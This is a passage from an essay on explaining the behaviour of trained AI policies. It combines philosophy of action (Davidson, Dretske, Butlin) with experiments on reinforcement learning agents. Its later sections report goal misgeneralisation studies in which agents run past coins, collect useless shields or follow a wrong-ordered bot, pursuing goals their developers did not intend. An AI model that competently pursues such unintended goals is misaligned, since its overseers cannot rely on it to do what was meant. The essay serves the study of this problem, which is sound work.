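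Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that people need to know over which inputs an explanation holds. Baron similarly distinguishes the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding, which includes being able to draw accurate conclusions about similar cases. A satisfying explanation may therefore fail the fourth test. One can check this by showing people new inputs and asking them what the policy will do.

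### Agents that act over time

A classifier's task ends with its output, but an agent trained by reward acts to get something later. So the question "Why did it go left rather than right?" may be about which feature of the situation made the difference, or about where each route would have led.

Early work on explaining reinforcement learning agents concentrated on consequences. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) translated an agent's situations and actions into terms people could understand, turned a user's question into an alternative policy, and compared its expected consequences with those of the agent's own policy. In a pilot survey, people tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions. Madumal and colleagues (2020) drew a causal diagram of the strategy game StarCraft II and fitted its equations while the agent trained. To answer a "why not" question,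 they compared the chain of effects from the agent's action with the chain from the alternative. They then ran the sort of study the fourth test calls for, with 120 participants. Those who received these causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received either of two other kinds. But the researchers had chosen the variables in the diagram, so the study doesn't show that the network's own classes matched them.

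Explaining an agent's action by its expected consequences is also difficult, because the agent's stored values may not show which consequences it expected. Many agents store a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) shows that the future behind a Q-value can't be recovered from the Q-value itself. In the paper's example, an agent's first move takes it to one of two places, and its best action in either place earns a reward of 2. The value of the starting point is therefore 2 whichever place the agent will go to.

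Their remedy is to keep a second record during training, a *belief map* of how often the agent can expect to be in each later situation. Whenever the training program updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule. If both records are tables that start at zero, multiplying each expected number of visits by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because they start with random parameters.

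They compared the map with simulations of what would happen next in blackjack. One agent had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its map overstated how often taking another card would put it over 21, which explains why it tended to stop too early. A simulation of the real game would not have shown this. The distinction matters for the Difference Condition because a stored estimate of a future loss can cause a present choice, whereas the loss itself can't. But the agent chooses by its Q-values, so altering the belief map alone would leave its choice unchanged. The map is therefore not the estimate that causes the choice. It is good evidence about what lies behind the Q-values, but it fails the second test if cited as the difference.

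More recent work uses several kinds of foil. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that compare the agent's action with one the user suggests, for instance by displaying the Q-values of both, broken down by type of situation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier methods that look for a small change to an Atari game's image that would alter the action, or work out what the agent would have done with a different goal. The paper itself looks for other actions that would have led to a better outcome, so the foil is a result rather than an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which can be read directly to explain a choice, whereas a trained network has no explicit list of them.

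*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of agents in controlled studies. It also reports that researchers have applied these methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Success in these environments is weak evidence that the methods would work for a robot with a camera. A grid world has few possible inputs, and the agent could encounter most of them, so the third test is much easier to pass.

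Some questions also can't be answered well by looking at a single action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of all requests. Any one of those choices may be reasonable, and only the frequency needs explaining. They define a behaviour as a function that assigns each policy a number for how strongly it shows that behaviour, usually an average over a fixed set of inputs. Someone who asks "why does it do this so much?" is then comparing the policy with one that would score lower.

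For the tile policies, such a measure could be the average score on a fixed set of orange tiles like the one in the earlier table. If the policy is r − kg − b, where k is the weight on green, the average is 1.00 − 0.65k. With k = 1 the average is 0.35 and the beak moves, but it stops moving once k reaches about 1.54. We can therefore answer "Why does the policy peck at orange tiles rather than leave them alone?" by citing a parameter, the weight on green, which is too low. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to give such answers, but have not built such a method. One of the three traces a number like this average back to the training records that most influenced it.

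## When a cause of behaviour is also a reason

A tile's being red can explain why Sophie pecked at it and left another alone, just as the wind can explain why one door slammed and another didn't. But nobody thinks the door had a reason for slamming, so a cause needs some further feature before it counts as a reason. Philosophers disagree about what that feature is.

### Three kinds of reason

A *normative reason* favours an action, a *motivating reason* is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, and an *explanatory reason* is whatever explains what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful, although she isn't. We can compare him with a self-driving car that brakes because its network has classified a shadow as a pedestrian:

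| Kind of reason | Othello | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | None | None |
| Motivating | Desdemona's supposed infidelity | A supposed pedestrian, if the car has motivating reasons at all |
| Explanatory | He believes that she is unfaithful | The network is in the state that pedestrians usually produce |

Othello's motivating reason differs from his explanatory reason because he thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs. For the car, only the motivating reason is in dispute.

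An agent can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a sugar tax would reduce child obesity, but a corrupt minister introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, a car might stop when people are at a crossing only because its policy responds to the painted stripes. The people's presence is a reason to stop, but it doesn't cause the car to stop.

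### Having a reason without acting for it

Suppose a woman vacuums her house early in the morning. She won't have time later, and the noise will annoy a neighbour she dislikes. She regards both facts as reasons, yet she may be acting on only one. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason she acts for is the one that causes her action. According to a course handout, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his main argument was that there is no real alternative to this view.

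For Davidson, the cause is a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire or similar attitude. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons fit into the explanation. The woman, after all, considers her neighbour and her timetable, not her mental states.

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses a request that is both dangerous and unrelated to the company's business. If it would have helped with an equally dangerous request that was related to the business, the danger was not why it refused.

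Davidson also saw that causing an action isn't enough to make something the reason for it. Brewer discusses Davidson's example of an exhausted climber who is holding another climber on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and realises that she could let go. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens, and the other climber falls. Her belief and desire gave her a reason to let go and caused her to do so, but she didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

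Suppose a car's network detects a real pedestrian, the extra computation overheats the processor, and a safety switch responds to the heat by applying the brakes. The pedestrian is a good reason to stop, but causes the car to stop only by accident.

### Dretske's answer

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from Davidson's thesis that reasons explain behaviour by causing it, as Kim notes in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), but he changed what reasons have to explain. On his account, which Ludwig sets out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), a piece of behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes a movement. We can ask what started the process, or why the internal state causes this movement rather than another.

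The thermostat in Ludwig's house turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is that someone wired the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. In Dretske's example of a computer cursor, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

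In Sophie's case, the structuring cause is her learning:

1. Before training, a certain state of her visual system occurs only when something red is in front of her. In Dretske's terms, the state *indicates* red.
2. When she pecks in this state, she gets grain. Pecking in other states earns her nothing.
3. The grain strengthens the connection between this state and pecking. Learning has *recruited* the state to control the movement because the state indicates red.
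4. The state now has the function of indicating red, and it can fail at this function. Dretske counts an internal state that controls behaviour in this way as a belief, or at least as something close to one.
5. A scarlet tile appears and triggers the state, which triggers a peck. The state's having indicated red explains why it leads to a peck rather than to a flap of the wings.

Dretske treats desire as part of the same process. Sophie's desire for grain is her tendency to form such connections when grain follows.

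This account separates reasons from the other causes. The wind was not a reason for the door to slam, because no learning connected the two. In the overheating car, training had connected pedestrian detection to the network's braking command, but the car stopped through the safety switch, a route that training had not established. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, doubts that the account can settle which of several conditions a state was recruited to indicate, such as whether a light is on or whether food is available.

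### Why training favours the class

The exact array of numbers the camera has just sent has probably never occurred before, so training can't have recruited anything in response to it. Many of the training photographs, however, shared a feature. The exact array can therefore trigger the beak's movement, but only the shared feature can help explain why the network has this response. This difference between the class and the exact input doesn't depend on proportionality, because it rests on what happened in training, whereas proportionality concerns what would have happened with a different input.

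A network that memorises one training photograph, perhaps a mislabelled picture of a blue tile, is an exception, because training has selected a response to that photograph or to something very close to it.

The argument also doesn't cover every member of the generalisation class. If the beak moves for some pictures of static, those pictures are in the class, but none appeared in training, so they had no role in producing the response. On Dretske's account, "because the tile was red" may describe the structuring cause better than "because the photograph was in the class".

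### Gradient descent

Sophie's grain strengthened one connection, but a network's training program uses *gradient descent*, which adjusts every weight after each example or small batch of examples. A small example shows why this method is still selective enough for recruitment.

Suppose a policy has two inputs. One is 1 if the tile is red and −1 if it isn't, and the other is 1 if the photograph has glare in it and −1 if it doesn't. The policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The right score is 1 for a red tile and −1 for any other. After each photograph, the training program finds the error, which is the right score minus the actual one. It multiplies the error by each input and adds a tenth of the result to that input's weight. Both weights start at zero:

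| Photograph | Score | Error | New weight on red | New weight on glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, glare | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Red, no glare | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Not red, glare | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Not red, no glare | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Every photograph changed both weights. The changes to the glare weight cancelled out because glare was as common with red tiles as with others. The weight on red kept growing because redness was correlated with the right answer. This meets Dretske's requirement that a connection grow because of what the input indicates.

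In this example the policy receives "red" ready-made, just as Sophie could see red before her training. A deep network starts with random weights, so training has to build the internal state that indicates red and connect it to the beak. The two can develop together. If a unit's activity correlates even slightly with the right answer, its connection to the output tends to grow, and the weights leading into the unit change in ways that reduce the error further. The indicator may also be a pattern across many units, like the matching inputs in the thirty-six-weight network. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes image classifiers in this way. Training tends to preserve combinations of weights through which the pattern for pandas produces the output "panda".

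Gradient descent may even help with one of Ludwig's objections to Dretske. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could recruit a state for a role as flexible as a belief's. Someone who believes that you have insulted them might hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on their other beliefs and desires. When grain follows a peck, it strengthens a link to pecking, which can't explain why a state leads to different actions in different circumstances. Gradient descent is a more promising candidate because it adjusts every weight across millions of varied examples, so it can shape what a state does in combination with others.

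### A duplicate with no training history

Suppose a random-number generator happened to print the trained network's exact parameters. A machine that used them would move its beak for the same photographs and respond the same way to every intervention. On Dretske's account, the trained network has something like beliefs and the duplicate doesn't, because no learning connected the duplicate's internal states to its beak.

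Ludwig makes the same point about people. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons, and this is especially clear if you imagine being that person. Butlin instead accepts that a "swampman", the philosophers' term for a chance replica of a living adult, would not immediately be an agent.

Ordinary copies don't raise this problem, because a downloaded network has its parameters as a result of the original's training. Policies that a programmer writes by hand are a more practical test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement we would have to include thermostats, and also plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He grants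 that fully defending the requirement would take more than this.

Once we know a network's parameters, its training history doesn't help us predict its behaviour. The trained network and its duplicate will do the same thing on every input, so anyone who wants to know a system's reasons in order to predict it should treat them alike. The history matters for explaining why a policy with this generalisation class exists.

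### Whether past training does any present work

Ludwig's deeper objection is that Sophie's state comes to represent red too late to explain why it is connected to pecking. By Dretske's definition, the state represents red only once learning has already made that connection. If we replace "it represents red" with its definition in "The state causes pecking because it represents red," we get roughly "The state causes pecking because it causes pecking because it indicated red." This treats the fact that there is an explanation as the explanation itself. Dretske could instead say that a state represents whatever it has indicated in the past, but then nearly everything would represent something.

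As Ludwig says, the connection exists because the state indicated red during training. This is a serious problem for Dretske's claim that the content of a belief explains behaviour. It matters much less when we are choosing whether to explain the behaviour by the tile's redness or by its exact pixels, because redness is still part of the explanation even if we never say that anything represents it.

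According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics also complained that Dretske explained a general link instead of any particular movement. The article's proposed repair is to extend his treatment of behaviour to mental states. Dretske was aware of this kind of worry. *It Is What You Think* quotes a passage in which he describes how the fact that something is a belief can seem as irrelevant to an action as the fact that a brick was made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

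Critics could raise the same objection about training, since the beak would move however the parameters got their present values. But training gave the network the disposition that the tile triggers, whereas nothing about Hoboken made the brick hard. Training still affects today's movement only through the present parameters, so if we could read those, we would not need the history to find out what the policy responds to. When the policy is opaque, its history is useful evidence of what it responds to.

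Dretske's distinction doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument either. Ludwig points out that there are physical structuring causes as well as physical triggering ones. For a network, a complete record of the weight changes would explain why the connection exists without mentioning red. We then have to defend the explanation in terms of redness as before, by arguing that it need not compete with one in terms of the underlying details.

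### Classifiers and agents

If Dretske is right, even a network that only labels pictures performs actions. Butlin considers AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learns to produce its outputs selectively, using internal states that indicate what is in the image, so it meets Dretske's conditions just as a network trained by reward does. Butlin thinks the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet pursues no goal and, like a heart, has a function without being an agent.

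In his view, AlexNet's training lacks sensitivity to *instrumental value*, which is an output's usefulness for getting something later. *Q-learning*, the method behind a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, has this sensitivity. Suppose a robot pigeon can either peck at a nearby tile for 1 grain or go through a door into a room where a peck earns 10. Going through the door earns nothing in itself, and either peck ends the round. The robot stores a Q-value, or estimate of future reward, for each action, starting at zero. After each action, the training program calculates the error in the estimate:

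R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the robot has just received, and Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the action it took. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in its new situation, which is zero if the round has ended. The factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program adds half the error to the estimate each time. The first peck in the room has an error of 10, so the estimate for that peck rises to 5. The next time the robot goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25, which is already higher than the 1 grain available nearby.

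The robot now favours the door because of what going through it leads to. AlexNet's training couldn't produce anything like this, because it compares each output with the right answer and takes no account of what comes next. Butlin therefore defines an agent as a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, where the learning used information about how outputs affect later inputs and served to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. He applies the definition to a range of systems:

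| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by reward, then frozen | Yes | The right kind of learning produced its responses |
| Program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer | No | It has not learned |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| Network that learned from examples to copy an agent trained by reward | No | Its own learning ignored later effects |
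| Language model trained only to predict text | No | In training, its outputs didn't affect later inputs |

The slot machines show that reward alone isn't enough to make something an agent. By the same reasoning, a network rewarded for each correct peck would not be an agent if its pecks didn't affect which tile came next.

The copying network is a kind of duplicate that engineers can build. It may behave exactly like the original, yet Butlin counts only the original as an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as a criterion for agency. This criterion doesn't mention history, so a chance duplicate of a system that meets it would meet it too. The robot pigeon probably wouldn't meet it, because it stores only a number for each action and no record of what the action leads to.

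Butlin was judging language models such as GPT-3, which learned only to predict text. When a chatbot writes a reply, each word becomes part of the input for the next. If developers train it with a reward for the whole reply, training can favour a word because of what it leads to. On Butlin's criterion, such a chatbot could be an agent.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems trained by reward can be minimal agents, but he applies the term "action for reasons" only to those that use a model of their environment to search ahead. The two kinds of system behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the robot pigeon's estimates have settled at 10 for the peck in the room, 9 for the door and 1 for the nearby tile, and someone removes the grain from the room. The robot will go through the door six more times before its estimate for the door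 falls below 1. A robot that searched ahead would stop going as soon as its model showed that the room was empty.

### Treating something as a reason

Many philosophers set a higher standard for acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Warren Quinn, in which a person is simply disposed to turn on a radio but sees no point in doing so. This person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. If that is right, someone who acts for a reason must take something to count in favour of the action.

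The tile policy r − g − b is like Quinn's person with the radio. A red tile appears and the beak moves, but nothing in the formula represents redness as a point in favour of pecking. Dretske's appeal to history doesn't remove the difficulty, because turning on the radio would seem just as pointless if past rewards had given Quinn's person the disposition to do it. Ludwig similarly notes that an explanation by reasons should show what favoured the behaviour from the agent's point of view, and that it isn't clear whether Dretske's account does this.

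The main objection to the higher standard is that animals and young children seem to act for reasons, although they may be unable to think of anything as a reason. How serious the objection is depends on what "taking" involves. If it means believing that something is a reason, Sophie probably can't do it. Some philosophers require only that the consideration seem to be a reason, in a way that resembles perception, and it is less obvious that a pigeon can't manage that. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe a more demanding human capacity to settle what to do through reflection. One can doubt that a system has this capacity and still accept that it acts for reasons in a weaker sense.

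A robot that searches ahead comes closer to the standard than the tile policy does. It chooses the door because its model predicts that the door leads to grain, and the choice changes if the prediction changes. The calculation therefore includes the connection between the consideration and the action. Whether the robot takes the grain as a reason depends on whether "taking" requires more than this kind of responsiveness.

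### The intentional stance

Dennett's own standard is much lower. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires. On this view, the chance duplicate and the copying network have reasons if the originals do, because the same predictions work for them.

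The standard may even admit a thermostat, which we can predict by supposing it wants the room to be warm and believes it is cold. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks we can learn something from describing a thermostat this way, but that the description is also flawed. A single mechanism explains all the behaviour the description covers, so talk of beliefs seems to add nothing. The same objection applies to r − g − b, which is one line of arithmetic. It is weaker against a large network, where different internal processes may lead to the same action and nobody can state the mechanism briefly.

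Davidson's problem shows that to identify the reason someone acted for, we need successful predictions in cases where the candidate reasons predict different behaviour. "She wants to save time" and "she wants to annoy her neighbour" both predict that the woman will vacuum early, so her doing it doesn't tell us which reason she acted for. Their predictions differ for days when the neighbour is away or when the woman has the afternoon free.

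## When several classes fit the same training

An input on which two candidate classes disagree plays the same role for a trained policy as a day when the neighbour is away, but training may not contain such an input. The scarlet, crimson, green and cyan tiles could not separate r − g − b from r − 2g − b. Every policy of the form r − kg − b gets all four tiles right if k is between 0 and about 7.1. Adding an orange tile to the training would narrow this range but still leave infinitely many values of k that disagree about some other colour.

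### Grue emeralds and cows at night

Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

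Goodman pointed out that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the term artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman held that we may rely on "green" because people have a long record of using it in predictions. A network has no such record, so his answer gives us no reason to expect the network to generalise according to the categories our words describe.

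Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem* is about what a mental state represents. Suppose someone is in the same mental state when they see a horse and when they see a cow on a dark night. We want to say that the state means "horse" and the person is mistaken about the cow. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person is never mistaken. Dretske tried to solve this by saying that a state means whatever caused it during training, when the person saw only horses. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would have caused the state during training too, if the teacher had shown one. Likewise, if a network never received pictures of static in training, that doesn't show that it learned "red" instead of "red or static".

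Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training and still behave differently on later inputs. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting parameters, and on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others.

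### Coins, walls and corners

A policy can fail on new inputs by becoming incompetent, like a car that stops steering. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it stays competent but pursues something other than what its developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

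This rules out the coin as the main thing the agent was responding to, but it leaves both the wall and the rightward direction. The experimenters separated these by making the end wall permeable:

| What the agent might respond to | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | No prediction without a coin |
| The wall | Gets the coin | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
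| The rightward direction | Gets the coin | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |
| *What happened* | Gets the coin | Usually runs to the end | Runs through, 114 times out of 114 |

The agent's network had a second output, the *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. So the part of the network that chose actions and the part that evaluated situations had learned different classes from the same levels, and neither part had learned to respond to the coin.

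Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. An agent trained without those levels still missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour too.

More varied training doesn't always help so quickly. In a maze game, the same researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

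Shah and colleagues found a similar case in which training did contain the distinguishing information. Their agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. It had never received a reward for a shield, but it had done well enough in training without learning that shields matter only when there are monsters. It collected more shields than intended, though fewer than an agent that always preferred them would have. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

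Another of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost reward at each step of the route, even though its past rewards were part of its input. The problem also occurs outside training by reward. The language model Gopher received ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for the unknown values" and "ask at least one question".

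Shah and colleagues follow Dennett's intentional stance and attribute to an agent any goal that fits its behaviour in some setting, so several goals can be right at once. "Gets the coin" and "runs to the end" described the CoinRun agent equally well before anyone moved the coin.

### The yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to go for yellow objects rather than lines.

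Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different explanation. They first noticed that the test was flawed because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze with pure colours, which cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes in total.

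The experimenters trained the first 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, though several had no preference. But when the experimenters made the line green, many agents preferred the line.

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent trained on a yellow line can therefore find it with the red channel alone or the green channel alone. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

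| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that relies on the green channel detects only the gem when given a red line and a yellow gem. It goes to the gem, so it seems to care about colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both but goes to the line, which in that channel looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so it seems to care about shape. Neither "yellow" nor "line" correctly names what it responds to, because it passes over a yellow gem for a green line and a red line for a yellow gem. A better description is "whatever looks most like the training goal in the green channel", which is hard to arrive at by thinking about how the maze looks to people.

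Which channel a particular agent uses depends on chance. When the experimenters trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered each a red line and a green line, the agents with a preference were split roughly evenly between the two. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer yellow gems to red lines. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second.

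Some other factor must therefore be involved. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both shape and colour. A further 100 agents trained on a red line should have had no choice of channel, since pure red appears in only one. In that channel a yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, so all of the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

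They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels. Only one agent was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A claim about what a policy responds to may therefore be true of one trained network but not of another produced by the same procedure. This is a problem for large models, because nobody can afford to train one 512 times to find out how typical it is.

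### Predicting which class an agent will learn

The training data, the network and the order of training might together determine the class, although the data alone don't. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the outcome from the training history alone.

Their agents received images of a maze containing an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The experimenters trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained a separate copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, making 108 agents in total. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of their training.

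The experimenters added one new colour, green, and two new shapes for the tests, making 24 objects in total. Each agent faced all 276 pairs of these objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training determined what it should do with two unfamiliar objects. The experimenters used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

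Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. So we can't predict whether an agent will respond to red just from knowing that its goal was red. That also depends on how easily the network learns the goal's other features.

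Early training had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it developed little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross. This resembles *blocking* in animals, in which an animal that already relies on one signal for food learns little about a second signal that accompanies it.

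Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates all this with ten numbers per agent instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each feature has a value, and the value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the values of the goal's features until v reaches a ceiling, which the researchers fit to the data and which comes out at about 1.43. In a simplified version, the change in each feature's value is

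(strength of the feature / total strength of the goal's two features) × (1.43 − current value of the goal).

The strengths measure how readily the network learns each feature. The fitted ones are 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamond and 8.88 for cross. If every value starts at zero, the results are:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
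| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.81 when training on the red cross begins. Only 0.62 remains to be gained, and a third of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends up worth 0.41 instead of 0.95. Suppose we offer a red ring and a blue cross to the agents in the last two rows, which trained on the same two goals in different orders. If we count only colour for the ring and only shape for the cross, the first agent should prefer the ring by 1.02 to 0.41, while the second should be nearly indifferent.

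The full method starts the values slightly below zero and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 88% of the pairs that weren't near ties. Accuracy fell to 79% when the researchers excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than chance.

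A version that uses only the last stage of training got 77% instead of 88%, so the earlier stage matters too. But a version that uses both stages and ignores their order got 87%. The order of the stages matters in particular cases but makes little difference on average.

The study used only one random seed for each training history, a weakness that the yellow-line experiments make hard to ignore. An agent's odd preference could be due to its history or to luck. Averages over many similar histories are more trustworthy than any single case. The importance of shape may also be peculiar to this kind of network. Still, Goodman's puzzle looks less hopeless for networks than for emeralds, because someone who wants to know which class a network will learn can train similar networks and see which class they learn.

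### What one agent's behaviour can reveal

Often an observer has no similar agents to compare, only the record of one agent's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can in principle infer from such a record. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever the model predicts will work best. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, which means its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer also knows these effects but does not know the model.

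An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if at least one decision is not best under any model that fits the record. The observer can then be sure that the agent won't take that decision. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one in this way.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree completely about the original patients, including how recovery goes together with blood pressure:

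| Treatment | Recoveries without the drug (both models) | With the drug (first model) | With the drug (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one with the second will choose A. Watching a system treat the original patients cannot show which model it has.

The record shows what happens to the 40% of patients who had good blood pressure anyway. All of them recover with B, and half with A. The record doesn't show how many of the other 60% the system expects to recover once the drug changes their blood pressure, so it could be anywhere from none to all of them. With the drug, the expected recovery rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.0 for B and between 0.2 and 0.8 for A. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

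In general, when an intervention sets a variable Z to the value z and the outcome is simply success or failure, an observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(success, Z = z) > P_d*(success, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z).

The left side is the worst that d could do, and the right side is the best that d* could do. Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that B cured all of them while A cured a third. B's range would then be 0.9 to 1.0 and A's would be 0.3 to 0.4, so the observer could be certain that the system won't choose A. An observer can predict the system's choice when the new situation was already common in training.

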